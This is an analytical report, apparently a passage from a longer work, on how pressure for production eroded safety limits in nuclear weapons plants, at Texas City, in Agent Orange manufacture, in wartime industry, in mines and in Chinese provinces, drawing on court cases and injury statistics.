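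Prosecutors charged no individuals, partly, they said, because the Energy Department's culture had put production ahead of environmental law and the department had rewarded Rockwell accordingly. Members of the grand jury wanted to indict people from both organisations and wrote their own report, most of which the court kept sealed for some time. The plea documents are good evidence that the plant broke environmental law for years, but they contain little about the fire risk because the agents were not investigating it.

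### Dividing the agency

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and license commercial nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could do both. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. It gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons plants to another new agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known case of separating the promotion of a technology from its regulation, but it left out the plants whose output the government itself wanted. Hanford and Rocky Flats needed no licence before or after the change. The department that ordered the plutonium pits also set the safety requirements for the contractors who made them. After the Windscale fire, Britain similarly passed a law in 1959 that set up licensing for commercial reactors but exempted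 the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

In 1988, after a series of revelations about the weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The Board has five seats, a technical staff and inspectors who work at the main sites. It does not issue licences and cannot order a plant to stop. The law still describes the Energy Secretary as the "operator and regulator" of these plants (quoted in Department of Energy, 2026), and the Board advises the Secretary in both roles. Its strongest ordinary tool is a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must answer publicly but may reject.

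In 2019 the Board recommended safety improvements at the tritium plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, where an earthquake could start a fire and expose nearby workers to radiation. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then asked for yearly reports on the improvements the department was making anyway, and in April 2026 the department missed the deadline for a report.

### The halt at Los Alamos

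After Rocky Flats closed, pit work moved to a building called PF-4 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The main hazard there is criticality, a chain reaction that can start if workers put too much plutonium too close together. It can kill anyone nearby within days or weeks, without any explosion. Safety rules therefore limit how much plutonium may be in one place and specify how far apart the pieces must be. In August 2011, technicians broke these rules by placing eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left afterward, and further breaches were found.

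On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, halted most of the work in PF-4. He worked for the contractor that ran the laboratory, so the contractor was stopping its own work. The Board could not have ordered the halt, although its inspectors had been reporting the problems publicly. Work resumed in stages, and restoring nearly all of the high-hazard operations took more than three years.

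An internal estimate from 2013, which the Center for Public Integrity later reported, put the cost of closing the building at up to $1.36m a day. At that rate, three full years would cost about $1.5bn, but the real figure must be lower because some work resumed early. The effect on pit production is harder to state. Los Alamos had made 29 pits for one type of warhead by 2011 and did not certify another for the stockpile until October 2024. But it had already finished the earlier batch when McMillan stopped the work, so the halt delayed preparations for the next batch more than it interrupted deliveries.

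The case gives only modest support to the idea that separation helps. Outside inspectors made the breaches harder to ignore, and the laboratory accepted major disruption to correct them. But the breaches had gone on for at least two years, and the government did not urgently need pits in 2013. A director who stopped work in the same building now would halt one of the government's most urgent weapons programmes.

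### The new demand for pits

US law calls for at least 80 new pits a year by 2030. In 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, with a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary*. The contractor has started moving PF-4 to round-the-clock work, according to a Board inspection report cited by Defense Daily. In October 2026 the government authorised full construction of the main building for a second pit plant, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*.

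The pressure has reached the safety rules. In August 2025 the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, set up a team to improve pit production. The team's tasks include reducing safety analysis requirements and re-examining the controls against criticality. The same month, the deputy energy secretary ordered a separate 120-day study of the pit programme. In an April 2026 letter to Wright, DNFSB (2026) complained that the department had given it neither the team's draft plan nor the finished study. The board was also still waiting for the yearly report on criticality safety, the issue that closed PF-4 in 2013.

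By then the Board could do much less about it. It lost its quorum of three when its chair retired on 31 January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. A week before that term ended, the Board had sent the department a report on safety at PF-4. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that after a year without a quorum the Board could offer only "nonbinding advice", according to The Spokesman-Review. *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities*, by the campaign group CCNS, reported that in August 2026 the Board still had one member and could not issue formal recommendations. CCNS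 blames the vacancies on administrations of both parties.

The Board's letters to Congress give a rough measure of its access to information. The Board reported no denials for the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025), and no formal denials but a number of delays for the second half (DNFSB, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). It wrote that these problems coincided with "a considerable increase in production".

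Some of the denials concern meetings and schedules, but others have more to do with safety. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, the NNSA approved permanent exemptions from the basic safety-analysis rules for two projects. It refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind them, saying they were for internal use. It also paused its support for a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous. The Board could not carry out that review.

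The NNSA has withheld some documents because it considers them "pre-decisional" and others because it thinks they cover buildings outside the Board's jurisdiction. Some officials have also argued that a board without a quorum is not owed answers. The Board has the better case under the law, which requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary" and lets the Secretary refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or has no need for the information. The NNSA's first two arguments are not absurd, though, since many of the reports mix nuclear and other work. The Board won a similar dispute after 2018, when Congress stepped in and the two agencies eventually signed an agreement on access. The current dispute was unresolved in November 2026, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the Board's limited access to the nuclear site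 in Nevada.

Fewer people outside the organisation that wants the pits can now check safety at PF-4 and Pantex. The department can also withdraw that outside check without changing any law, because the Board depends on the department for information and on the president for members. None of this shows that either facility has become more dangerous. The NNSA may be removing rules that add paperwork and little safety, and the Board noted some "recent productive engagements" with the department.

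How much harm a slower schedule would do is also disputed. CCNS says a government study of plutonium ageing, released in August 2026, shows that age is not affecting the weapons in the stockpile. If CCNS is right, the country could wait longer for new pits. But the group opposes pit production, and the government also wants pits for new warhead designs. The condition of the old pits does not determine whether those are needed.

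### Records that are missing

Three serious nuclear accidents happened within a month in 1957: the first large fire at Rocky Flats, the explosion of a waste tank at the Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym on 29 September, and the fire at Windscale. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the Kyshtym accident until 1989. Historians have since seen some Soviet records, but far fewer than the American and British ones, and China has released very little about its plutonium plants. The records are thinnest for the countries where the state had the most control over output and safety, so nobody can say with much confidence whether their safety limits failed more often than the AEC's.

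The American record is uneven too. Hanford's papers came out because residents and journalists demanded them, while plants that faced less local pressure may have comparable files that nobody has asked to see. Officials decide what to declassify and can hold back the most embarrassing papers along with the most sensitive. Some decisions were never written down, and managers who expected an inquiry may have chosen their words carefully. A recorded objection to a risky practice is also much easier to find than evidence of a practice that nobody questioned.

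The public can wait decades for facts that the officials involved knew at once. It waited about 37 years to learn about the Green Run and about 30 for Penney's report. Documents that would show how the current pit programme treats safety may take as long to become public. Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued the Energy Department and the NNSA in August 2026 for a withheld study of pit production (Horwath, 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*).

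## Chemicals made to government order: what court records show

Lawsuits can make internal documents public much sooner than declassification does. A fertiliser cargo exploded at Texas City, Texas, in April 1947, and by May 1950 a judge had heard nearly 20,000 pages of testimony about how the government came to make it. But each side in a lawsuit picks its evidence to win, so a trial record can mislead in ways that an archive does not. The litigation over Texas City, and later over the herbicide Agent Orange, also settled who pays when a product made to government order does harm. People have more reason to defend a safety limit if they will bear the loss when it fails.

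### Fertiliser from idle ordnance plants

After the Second World War, the United States had to feed the people of occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. It could not ship enough food, so it decided to send fertiliser. The Army had about 15 idle ordnance plants that could make 70,000 tons a month, and in 1946 the government ordered them back into operation, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalehite et al. v. United States* (1953). The Army paid companies such as du Pont and Hercules Powder their costs plus a fixed fee to run the plants. It also wrote the safety specifications, so it was responsible for both production and safety.

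The fertiliser was about 95% ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of high explosives. An Army plan of June 1946 specified how to make the fertiliser, largely copying the method of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that had produced it since 1943. Ammonium nitrate absorbs water and cakes, so the plants coated the grains with clay and a mixture of paraffin, rosin and petrolatum. The coating kept the product usable but added fuel to a substance that supplies oxygen to fires.

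The plan let the plants start emptying their kettles at 200°F, and they packed the product into paper bags while it was still hot. In January 1947 the railroads' Bureau of Explosives wrote to the Army about a boxcar fire and suggested bagging at a lower temperature. The federal appeals court ruling *In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation* (5th Cir. 1952) gives the proposed temperature as 120°F. The officers in charge of the plants replied that this would cut production to less than half of what the programme required, and the Army kept the temperature at 200°F. The officers could have left the product in the kettles for longer, which would have reduced output, or installed cooling equipment, which would have cost money.

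Captain Hirsch, a plant commander, had asked headquarters to set a maximum loading temperature because heat was ruining the bags. Headquarters answered that this was a matter of "process control" and did not belong in the specifications. Hirsch took the reply to mean that his plant should not concern itself with the fertiliser's condition on arrival. Headquarters called that a distortion but still set no maximum.

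The Army also did not fully investigate how dangerous the product was. During the war, a government board commissioned tests of its fire and explosion hazards, then ended them midway against the laboratory's advice. The bags were labeled "Fertilizer (Ammonium Nitrate)" with the nitrogen content, but carried no warning. Federal transport rules required at most an "oxidizing material" label, and waived even that for bags under 200 lb, including these 100 lb bags.

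### The explosion and the first trial

French buyers owned the cargo by the time it reached the port at Texas City. Agents of the French government kept it in a warehouse for three weeks and hired the longshoremen who loaded it onto the steamship Grandcamp. Soon after 8 a.m. on 16 April, the longshoremen saw smoke in a hold containing 880 tons of the cargo. The captain had the hatch closed and filled the hold with steam. This is a normal way to smother a fire at sea, but it does little against a material that supplies its own oxygen.

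The ship exploded at 9:12. Fire spread to a second ship, the High Flyer, which carried sulphur and more of the fertiliser and exploded early the next morning. More than 560 people died, including 27 of the town's 29 firefighters, and about 3,000 were injured.

About 8,500 people and businesses sued the United States. The trial judge found for them on all 80 or so charges of negligence and named about 160 officials who had contributed. He concluded that the Army should never have made the fertiliser, that its coating did the most to make it explosive, and that the cargo had ignited by itself because the plants had bagged it too hot. In the test case, he awarded $75,000 to the widow and son of Henry Dalehite.

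These findings give little help in deciding which of the 80 charges mattered, because the judge accepted them all. The evidence on temperature was also incomplete. Some witnesses thought that a large mass of the fertiliser could ignite by itself at around 300°F, but the government offered extensive evidence that the bags left the plants much cooler than that, and there was no evidence of how hot they were when they were loaded aboard ship. The correspondence about bagging is more reliable, because officers wrote it before the disaster and nobody disputed its contents. It shows that the Army rejected a cooler process three months before the explosion because the change would have reduced output.

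### Dalehite and the protection of planning

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States when its employees cause harm through negligence. It excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused the discretion. The outcome of the Texas City case depended on how far down the chain of command that exclusion applied.

The Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to three. The majority held that the exclusion covered both the decision to export fertiliser and the plans, specifications and schedules for carrying it out. Since the plan fixed the coating, the bagging temperature and the label, officials had made all three choices "at a planning rather than operational level". The exclusion also covered subordinates who followed the plan. The victims would therefore have lost even if every finding of negligence had been correct.

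The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the fact that bagging the fertiliser at a lower temperature would have greatly raised costs or reduced production. The majority thought that courts had no power to call the decision to bag it hotter negligent. It added that the Army had made and shipped the fertiliser for more than three years "without even minor accidents", which is hard to reconcile with the boxcar fire that the same opinion describes a few paragraphs later.

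Justice Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that nobody should be able to sue over the decision to send aid. But he considered bag temperature and label wording a manufacturer's ordinary business, and a private manufacturer would have had to pay for such mistakes. He saw liability as one of the law's best ways to encourage care. He wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court would be allowing "one free disaster" for each new product if a producer could defend itself by pointing to what the rest of the industry did.

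Jackson had the better argument about incentives, because under the majority's test an official who writes a dangerous practice into a plan gains more protection than one who leaves it to factory workers. The majority's reading of the statute is still defensible, because Congress had explicitly excluded even abuses of discretion.

### Compensation without fault

Eight years after the explosion, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 378* (1955), in which it accepted a "compassionate responsibility" for the losses and told the Army to pay without deciding who had been at fault. The act capped each claim at $25,000, a third of what the trial judge had awarded the Dalehites, and deducted most insurance payments. Insurers were not reimbursed. The Army paid out about $16m, compared with about $200m sought in the original suits, though plaintiffs have an incentive to claim high amounts. Congress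 added more relief in *Public Law 86-381* (1959). One company, the Texas City Terminal Railway, had an uninsured loss of nearly $5m and refused to give up its claim in exchange for $25,000.

Anyone who accepted the money had to give the United States their right to sue others. The government used those rights to claim about $70m from France, which had owned the Grandcamp. To win, it now had to argue that ammonium nitrate was well known to be dangerous and that careless smoking had probably started the fire. France argued that the government's plants had bagged the fertiliser while it was too hot, the theory that had won the first trial.

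The second trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, sided with the United States in *Petition of Republic of France* (1959). He found that nobody had enforced a smoking ban and that a longshoreman's cigarette or match had started the fire. The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Republic of France & Compagnie Generale Transatlantique v. United States* (1961), agreeing with France that it would be "ironic indeed" to blame the ship's captain for not foreseeing an explosion that American officials had not foreseen either.

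Two trial judges heard much of the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about the cause, each blaming the party on trial. If the second judge was right, bagging at a lower temperature might not have prevented the fire, although a warning might have stopped the smoking. The first trial also went ahead without some records that the FBI refused to produce. The court record is therefore good evidence that the Army put output ahead of a safety measure, but not that this choice caused the deaths.

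### How dioxin gets into a herbicide

The US military sprayed Agent Orange in Vietnam to strip the leaves from forests and destroy crops. It was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. Some of it was contaminated with TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin.

The dioxin forms while a plant is making trichlorophenol, which it then turns into 2,4,5-T. Workers heat a chlorinated form of benzene with caustic soda under pressure. If the mixture gets too hot, pairs of trichlorophenol molecules lose a chlorine atom each and join to form TCDD, which passes into the finished weedkiller. Heat also speeds up the main reaction, so a plant behind on its orders has a reason to run hot. The makers and the government did not dispute that the amount of dioxin varied with the method of production (Federal Circuit, 1994).

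Dow Chemical began expanding its output of 2,4,5-T in 1964 to supply the military. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large companies, reported that 70 workers at Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan, then developed chloracne, a severe skin disease that dioxin can cause, and that 12 of the cases were serious. The Texas Observer (1974) reported 60 cases and said Dow had to close a plant in 1965. The timing is consistent with the expansion having overwhelmed the process controls. But workers at other 2,4,5-T plants, in New Jersey and Germany, also got chloracne, and no court found that military orders had made Dow run its reactors hotter.

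### Dow's limit and its rivals

In March 1965 Dow invited three competitors, Hooker Chemical, Diamond Alkali and Hercules, to Midland to discuss what dioxin does to people. Reporters learned of the meeting from company papers that surfaced in the veterans' lawsuits, and Time's *Dioxin Puts Dow on the Spot* (1983) described it. In a June 1965 letter, Dow scientist V.K. Rowe called dioxin "exceptionally toxic" and worried about the damage to the company if this became public, according to *Companies, U.S. knew dangers of Agent Orange*, an article on the website of the campaign group GMWatch.

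Dow later stated that its 2,4,5-T contained less than 1 part per million (ppm) of dioxin. Dow set this limit itself, and the figure comes from the company, not from a court. The limit may have been too high. *Frawley → Farnham memo, 12 July 1965*, an anonymous set of research notes, quotes an index of company documents. The index entry for the March meeting warns of "a real problem even at 1 ppm" for people exposed repeatedly, but this is unconfirmed without the minutes of the meeting.

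Other makers responded differently. John Frawley, a Hercules toxicologist, said in an affidavit that he first heard of the problem from Dow in February 1965, and that Dow's tests found very little dioxin in the Hercules product. Hercules then improved its process and began testing. From January 1966 to May 1970 it detected dioxin only once, at 0.1 ppm. If that is accurate, Hercules kept to a self-imposed limit far below Dow's during the years of heaviest military demand. But Frawley was giving evidence for a defendant, and he never had to defend the figures at trial.

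A sample of 2,4,5-T used in laboratory tests for birth defects contained 27 ppm of dioxin, and Dow traced it to Diamond Alkali. The figure came from Dow, a competitor that wanted to show its own product was cleaner, and one sample cannot represent years of production. SourceWatch's wiki page *Dioxins (Doc Index)* supports the general picture that some makers switched to a cleaner process after the meeting while others did not. The military bought from both groups, so one firm's restraint only partly protected soldiers.

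### What the government knew

Accounts of what the government knew conflict. GMWatch alleges that officials and companies both concealed the danger. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Agent Orange more extensive than reported* instead includes the allegation that the makers had known about dioxin since the 1950s and hid it from the government. The government certainly knew of a hazard by October 1969, when the White House science office announced restrictions on 2,4,5-T because of the birth-defect tests, but its contracts with Hercules had ended by then.

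In 1983 a federal judge ruled that Hercules and another maker, Wm. T. Thompson, had a complete defence because they had made what the government ordered. Before the judgment took effect, a new judge took over, withdrew that opinion and put both firms back in the case. The makers settled in May 1984, hours before the trial was due to begin, by creating a $180m fund. People on both sides still quote the 1983 opinion, but it no longer counts as a court finding about what anyone knew.

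The settlement ended the case without an admission from the firms, and the public never heard people such as Rowe and Frawley cross-examined. A protective order also kept much of the evidence from the public until after the settlement. Veterans who fell ill after 1994 received no payment from the settlement, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Agent Orange back in court*. Two of them sued, and in 2008 an appeals court held that the firms were immune because they had supplied the government.

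### Hercules and the bill for obeying

Hercules and Thompson asked the government to repay what they had spent on the settlement and their defence. Their lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the firms had made Agent Orange to precise specifications and under threat of civil and criminal penalties, according to the argument transcript in *Hercules, Incorporated v. United States*. The government had placed the orders under the Defense Production Act, which provided for those penalties.

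The claim that the government compelled production is more plausible for Thompson than for Hercules. Thompson was reluctant, while Hercules had wanted all of the business for itself, according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996). The specifications must also have left some things imprecise, since the dioxin content still depended on how each firm ran its plant.

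The firms lost by six votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). They had argued that a government which dictates a specification guarantees it. The majority agreed, but said the guarantee means only that a firm following the specification will be able to deliver an acceptable product. It does not cover claims by people the product injures. The firms also argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover their losses. The majority thought this very unlikely, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided, and Congress had set up separate procedures for making such promises openly. The Defense Production Act's liability clause did not help the firms, because it gives them a defence against claims, not a right to repayment. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have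 let the firms try to prove the promise at trial.

### Who loses when a limit fails

At Texas City the government had no legal duty to pay, and the companies that ran the plants worked for a fixed fee. Most of the loss therefore fell on residents, local businesses and insurers, who had no say in the fertilizer's bagging temperature.

The amount an agency expects to pay in claims can have a large effect on its decisions. Suppose that bagging at a lower temperature would have cut the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point a year. That would have been worth up to $2m a year to an agency that expected to pay the full $200m in claims, $160,000 to one that expected to pay $16m, and nothing to one with complete immunity. But this example overstates how much liability would have influenced the Army, because Congress paid the victims from general Treasury funds, so the payments did not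 reduce the budget of the office that had chosen the temperature.

Agent Orange is a more mixed case. Soldiers generally cannot sue the United States for injuries from their service, and after the *Hercules* decision the makers could not recover their costs from the government, so the government had little financial reason to pay for a cleaner product. The makers did pay, but about twenty years after the orders. According to the Department of Justice, a judge also ordered Hercules and Uniroyal in 1998 to repay the federal government for cleaning up dioxin at an Arkansas plant.

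*Hercules* arguably helps safety limits, because a firm that cannot recover its losses from the government has a reason to keep its process clean even when it cannot refuse the order. Dow's behaviour in 1965 fits this, since it feared for its business and pressed its rivals to act. The 2008 ruling has the opposite effect. If the government is immune, and the supplier is immune because it followed the government's orders, neither stands to lose money when a limit is broken, and compliance depends on conscience, reputation or an outside regulator.

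The main argument for immunity is that officials in an emergency must be free to accept risks. Judge Rives of the Fifth Circuit wrote that hunger in the devastated countries might have justified a "calculated risk" even if the Army had recognised some danger. Halving fertiliser output could have led to deaths abroad, and officials who expect to defend every such choice in court may always take the slower option.

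Jackson replied that nobody seemed to have calculated anything. He overstated this, because the plant commanders did weigh bagging temperature against output, but the drawback they reported was the condition of the paper bags, not the chance of an explosion. A government can also take a risk without leaving the victims to bear the loss. It can decide to bag at high temperatures and promise in advance to compensate anyone it harms, which would give it a reason to assess the danger properly. The emergency explains only the choices that affected output. The Army could have told the port, the railways and the ship's captain what it knew about the cargo without making any less fertiliser.

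## What injury and accident statistics show

Inquiries and trials follow disasters, so they reveal little about plants that faced the same demand without one. Injury statistics cover both kinds of plant, but most count injured workers rather than breached safety limits. They also leave out neighbours, so they would have missed most of the people who died at Silvertown.

### Safer per hour, more people hurt

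A scale-up can make each hour of work safer and still injure more people, because the total depends on how many hours people work:

total injuries = hours worked × injuries per hour

Suppose a plant's staff work 1 million hours a year and suffer 20 disabling injuries. The government triples the hours, and the plant cuts its injury rate by 20%, to 16 per million hours. Total injuries rise to 3 × 16 = 48, or 2.4 times the old number. A ministry can truthfully announce that the plant has become safer even though, as a union could point out, more than twice as many people are getting hurt. The rate is the better guide to whether care slipped, and the total to how much harm the expansion caused.

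During the Second World War, injuries in American manufacturing rose by 26% from 1942 to 1943, but the injury rate rose only from 19.9 to 20.0 per million hours worked. Kossoris (1944), in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943*, explained that hours had grown about as fast as injuries.

Large totals can also make work seem more dangerous than it was. Kossoris estimated 3,100 deaths in manufacturing in 1943, and his coverage figures imply a workforce of about 17 million, so roughly one worker in 5,500 died that year. The National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front* repeats a historian's view that defence jobs could be more dangerous than serving at the front. That may have been true of some jobs, but it cannot be true of factory work in general.

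### American war production

The bureau's surveys are the best record of how a very large expansion affected workers. They covered more than 50,000 workplaces a year and counted disabling injuries, meaning those that killed workers, permanently impaired them or kept them off work for a time.

As the war effort grew between 1940 and 1943, the injury rate in manufacturing rose by about 25%, according to an index in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris, 1945). The sector's rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities rose by 12% in 1941, but returned to about its 1940 level in 1942 and fell by a further 11% in 1944.

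The index probably makes the scale-up look somewhat safer than it was. It compares plants that reported in two successive years, so a factory that opened in 1942 could be included only in the comparison of 1942 with 1943. If new plants were more dangerous than old ones from the start, the index would not reflect that difference.

How dangerous the explosives industry appears depends heavily on which injuries one counts. The last two columns of the table show each industry's injury rate multiplied by the share of injuries that killed or totally disabled someone. These figures are rough because the published shares are rounded and only some plants supplied the details.

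| Industry | Injuries per million hours, 1943 | Injuries per million hours, 1944 | Deaths and total disabilities per million hours, 1943 | Deaths and total disabilities per million hours, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 20.0 | 18.4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Explosives | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Ammunition, except for small arms | 19.0 | 16.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shipbuilding | 31.5 | 23.6 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
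| Breweries | 35.3 | 46.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Explosives workers were less than a third as likely to be injured as the average factory worker. In 1944, brewery workers were almost nine times as likely to be injured as explosives workers. Kossoris took the low rate in explosives as proof that "extremely hazardous industries can be properly safeguarded". He was right about ordinary injuries, but explosives workers were about three times as likely as other factory workers to be killed or totally disabled in 1943, and about one and a half times as likely in 1944.

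### Did the most dangerous plants become safer?

The same bulletins contain some evidence that they did. Among 35 explosives plants that reported in both 1942 and 1943, injuries per hour worked fell by 28%. The following year, the rate fell by another 7% in a group of 56 plants. Days lost per hour worked, counting each death as 6,000 days, fell by 46% and then by 38%.

But hours worked at these plants rose by only 1% in each of those years. The plants became safer while output was high but after they had nearly stopped growing, so the figures don't show whether they could become safer while expanding. Testing that would require figures for the same plants from 1940 to 1942, when war orders were building up. The first comparison also includes only 35 of the 118 explosives plants in the 1943 survey.

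Shipbuilding provides better evidence of a deliberate effort. Its injury rate fell from 33.1 in 1942 to 23.6 in 1944, and Kossoris credited most of the later improvement to the accident-prevention work of the Maritime Commission, the agency that was ordering merchant ships. The commission probably promoted safety because injuries reduced output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) also called injuries an "impediment to our production program" and estimated that the accidents of 1943 alone would eventually lead to the loss of 274 million days of work.

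The war may have had the opposite effect on breweries. Kossoris attributed their worsening injury record largely to deteriorating equipment and packaging. If the war programme got new machinery first, it may have shifted some of the danger to industries that had to keep using old machines. A study of munitions plants alone would miss those injuries.

Higher output per hour did not always come with more injuries per hour. *Coal-Mine Accidents In The United States 1942* (Adams, 1944) reports that American coal miners produced more per hour in 1942 than ever before, yet had fewer accidents per hour than in any year since 1930. Better machinery could explain both, so the figures do not show that the miners worked faster without added risk.

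### When the product becomes more valuable

Wartime figures cannot isolate the effect of demand because war also changes the workforce, the machinery and the length of the working week. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test using American metal mines. Global markets set the price of metals, so a price rise makes a mine's output more valuable for reasons unrelated to how carefully the mine is run.

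When the price of a mineral rose by 1%, serious injuries and deaths at US mines rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%, according to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*. The data come from the US mine safety regulator and cover 1983 to 2015, according to Australasian Mine Safety Journal's *Mining safety research provides a link between demand and safety performance*.

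These effects are modest. If they held for a doubling of the price, which is a large extrapolation, serious injuries would rise by about 11% (2^0.15 = 1.11) and violations by about 9%. If hours worked also doubled, and the 11% rise applied to injuries per hour, total serious injuries would be about 2.2 times as high, mostly because of the extra hours rather than less care per hour.

Economic theory had not settled whether higher prices would make mines safer or more dangerous. Higher earnings let a mine replace worn equipment, which should reduce injuries, but each hour spent on training or repairs also costs more in lost output, which should discourage that work. Charles and colleagues separated the two effects and found that injuries fell when a price change only gave a firm more cash, and that the harm came from the higher value of production time.

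This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that stronger rewards for output draw effort away from care. It also suggests that government money for new buildings and equipment should make a plant safer, while a bonus for each extra ton or each week saved should make it less safe. A fixed-price contract might do less harm than a boom in the metals market because it does not raise the value of each additional ton, though a penalty for late delivery would restore the pressure. These conclusions about munitions are inferred from mines, and the study did not examine government orders.

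The rise in violations is especially relevant because violations are breaches of rules that a public authority enforces. Federal law requires inspectors to visit American mines regularly whatever the price of metal, but compliance still weakened when production became more profitable.

Research on coal mines found the same trade-off in the opposite direction. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, examined how mines responded to a disaster at another mine in the same state, which made a future accident look more costly. In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11% lower and accident rates were between 18% and 80% lower. The lost output was worth about two and a half times the estimated value of preventing those injuries and deaths.

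A government could use that last figure to argue for relaxing safety rules. The argument has some force, but it depends on the price the researchers put on a life, and the wide range for accidents makes the benefit uncertain. Mine disasters are also too rare for a comparison over a few years to measure precisely how much the extra caution reduced the chance of another.

### Chinese firms with friends in government

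In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, an NBER paper, the economists Fisman and Wang studied workplace deaths at companies close to the officials who oversee them. They counted a Chinese firm as politically connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. From 2008 to 2013, connected firms had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years.

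Part of this gap could arise because connected firms do more dangerous work. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) reports, in its preferred comparison, a death rate at connected firms two to three times that of other firms. An earlier draft (Fisman and Wang, 2013) reported five times. The death rate was higher at connected firms in both versions, but the change in the estimate is a good reason not to rely on an exact multiple.

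Dangerous firms might also hire former officials because they expect trouble, so the 2013 draft compared the same firms before and after connected executives arrived or left. It still found the difference. The connections seem to have helped firms avoid safety measures before an accident, since these firms had few inspections, if any. They were less useful afterwards. Fatal accidents reduced connected firms' share prices, and the connected executives tended to leave.

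The study indicates that closeness between suppliers and officials can weaken inspection without any change in the law. This evidence does not concern a scale-up directly, but it is relevant because a scale-up brings suppliers and officials closer together. The 2013 draft found that the gap was smaller in provinces where officials needed to meet safety quotas to win promotion, so the officials' own incentives also mattered.

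### Deaths that stop just below the ceiling

Those quotas came from a national programme that gave each Chinese province "death ceilings" for several types of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

If officials reported honestly, about as many provinces with a ceiling of 100 deaths should report 101 or 102 as report 98 or 99. Instead, the researchers found far more totals just below the ceiling than just above it, in every type of accident. Accidents do not stop when a province reaches its ceiling, so this pattern strongly suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers. They could have hidden deaths, moved them into another category or delayed reporting them.

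The programme may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave an incentive to improve safety to municipal officials, who are closer to the mines and factories than provincial governors are. Fisman and Wang interpreted this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But municipal officials may also be better placed to hide deaths, and the bunching alone does not show how much of the decline was real.

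The researchers also checked whether officials had over-reported deaths. A province's deaths in one year helped set its ceiling for the next, so officials with a good year might have reported extra deaths to avoid a stricter target, but the researchers found no evidence of this. An interview published by the American Economic Association includes the advice that anyone who sets such targets should expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure.

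The same warning applies to official figures on coal-mine deaths after October 2021, when China told its mines to raise output during a power shortage. The officials who report those deaths have a career interest in keeping the number down, and they may have more reason to conceal an accident when the government also wants more coal. A steady reported death rate would therefore be weak evidence that the mines had stayed safe.

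### The chemical industry's own rules

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of an industry setting its own safety rules. American chemical companies adopted it after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to follow codes of conduct on plant safety and pollution, but for years it had no explicit sanctions for members that broke them.

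*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared pollution by members and non-members and found that members reduced theirs more slowly. It concluded that some companies had joined for the good reputation and then done little, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join, which weakens a simple comparison like this. If firms with stubborn pollution problems were keener to join, members would look bad even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for something that pushed companies to join but did not otherwise affect pollution, and used only the differences in membership that it explained. They still found that the programme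 failed to reduce pollution. After weighting for toxicity, members' plants released about 16% more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

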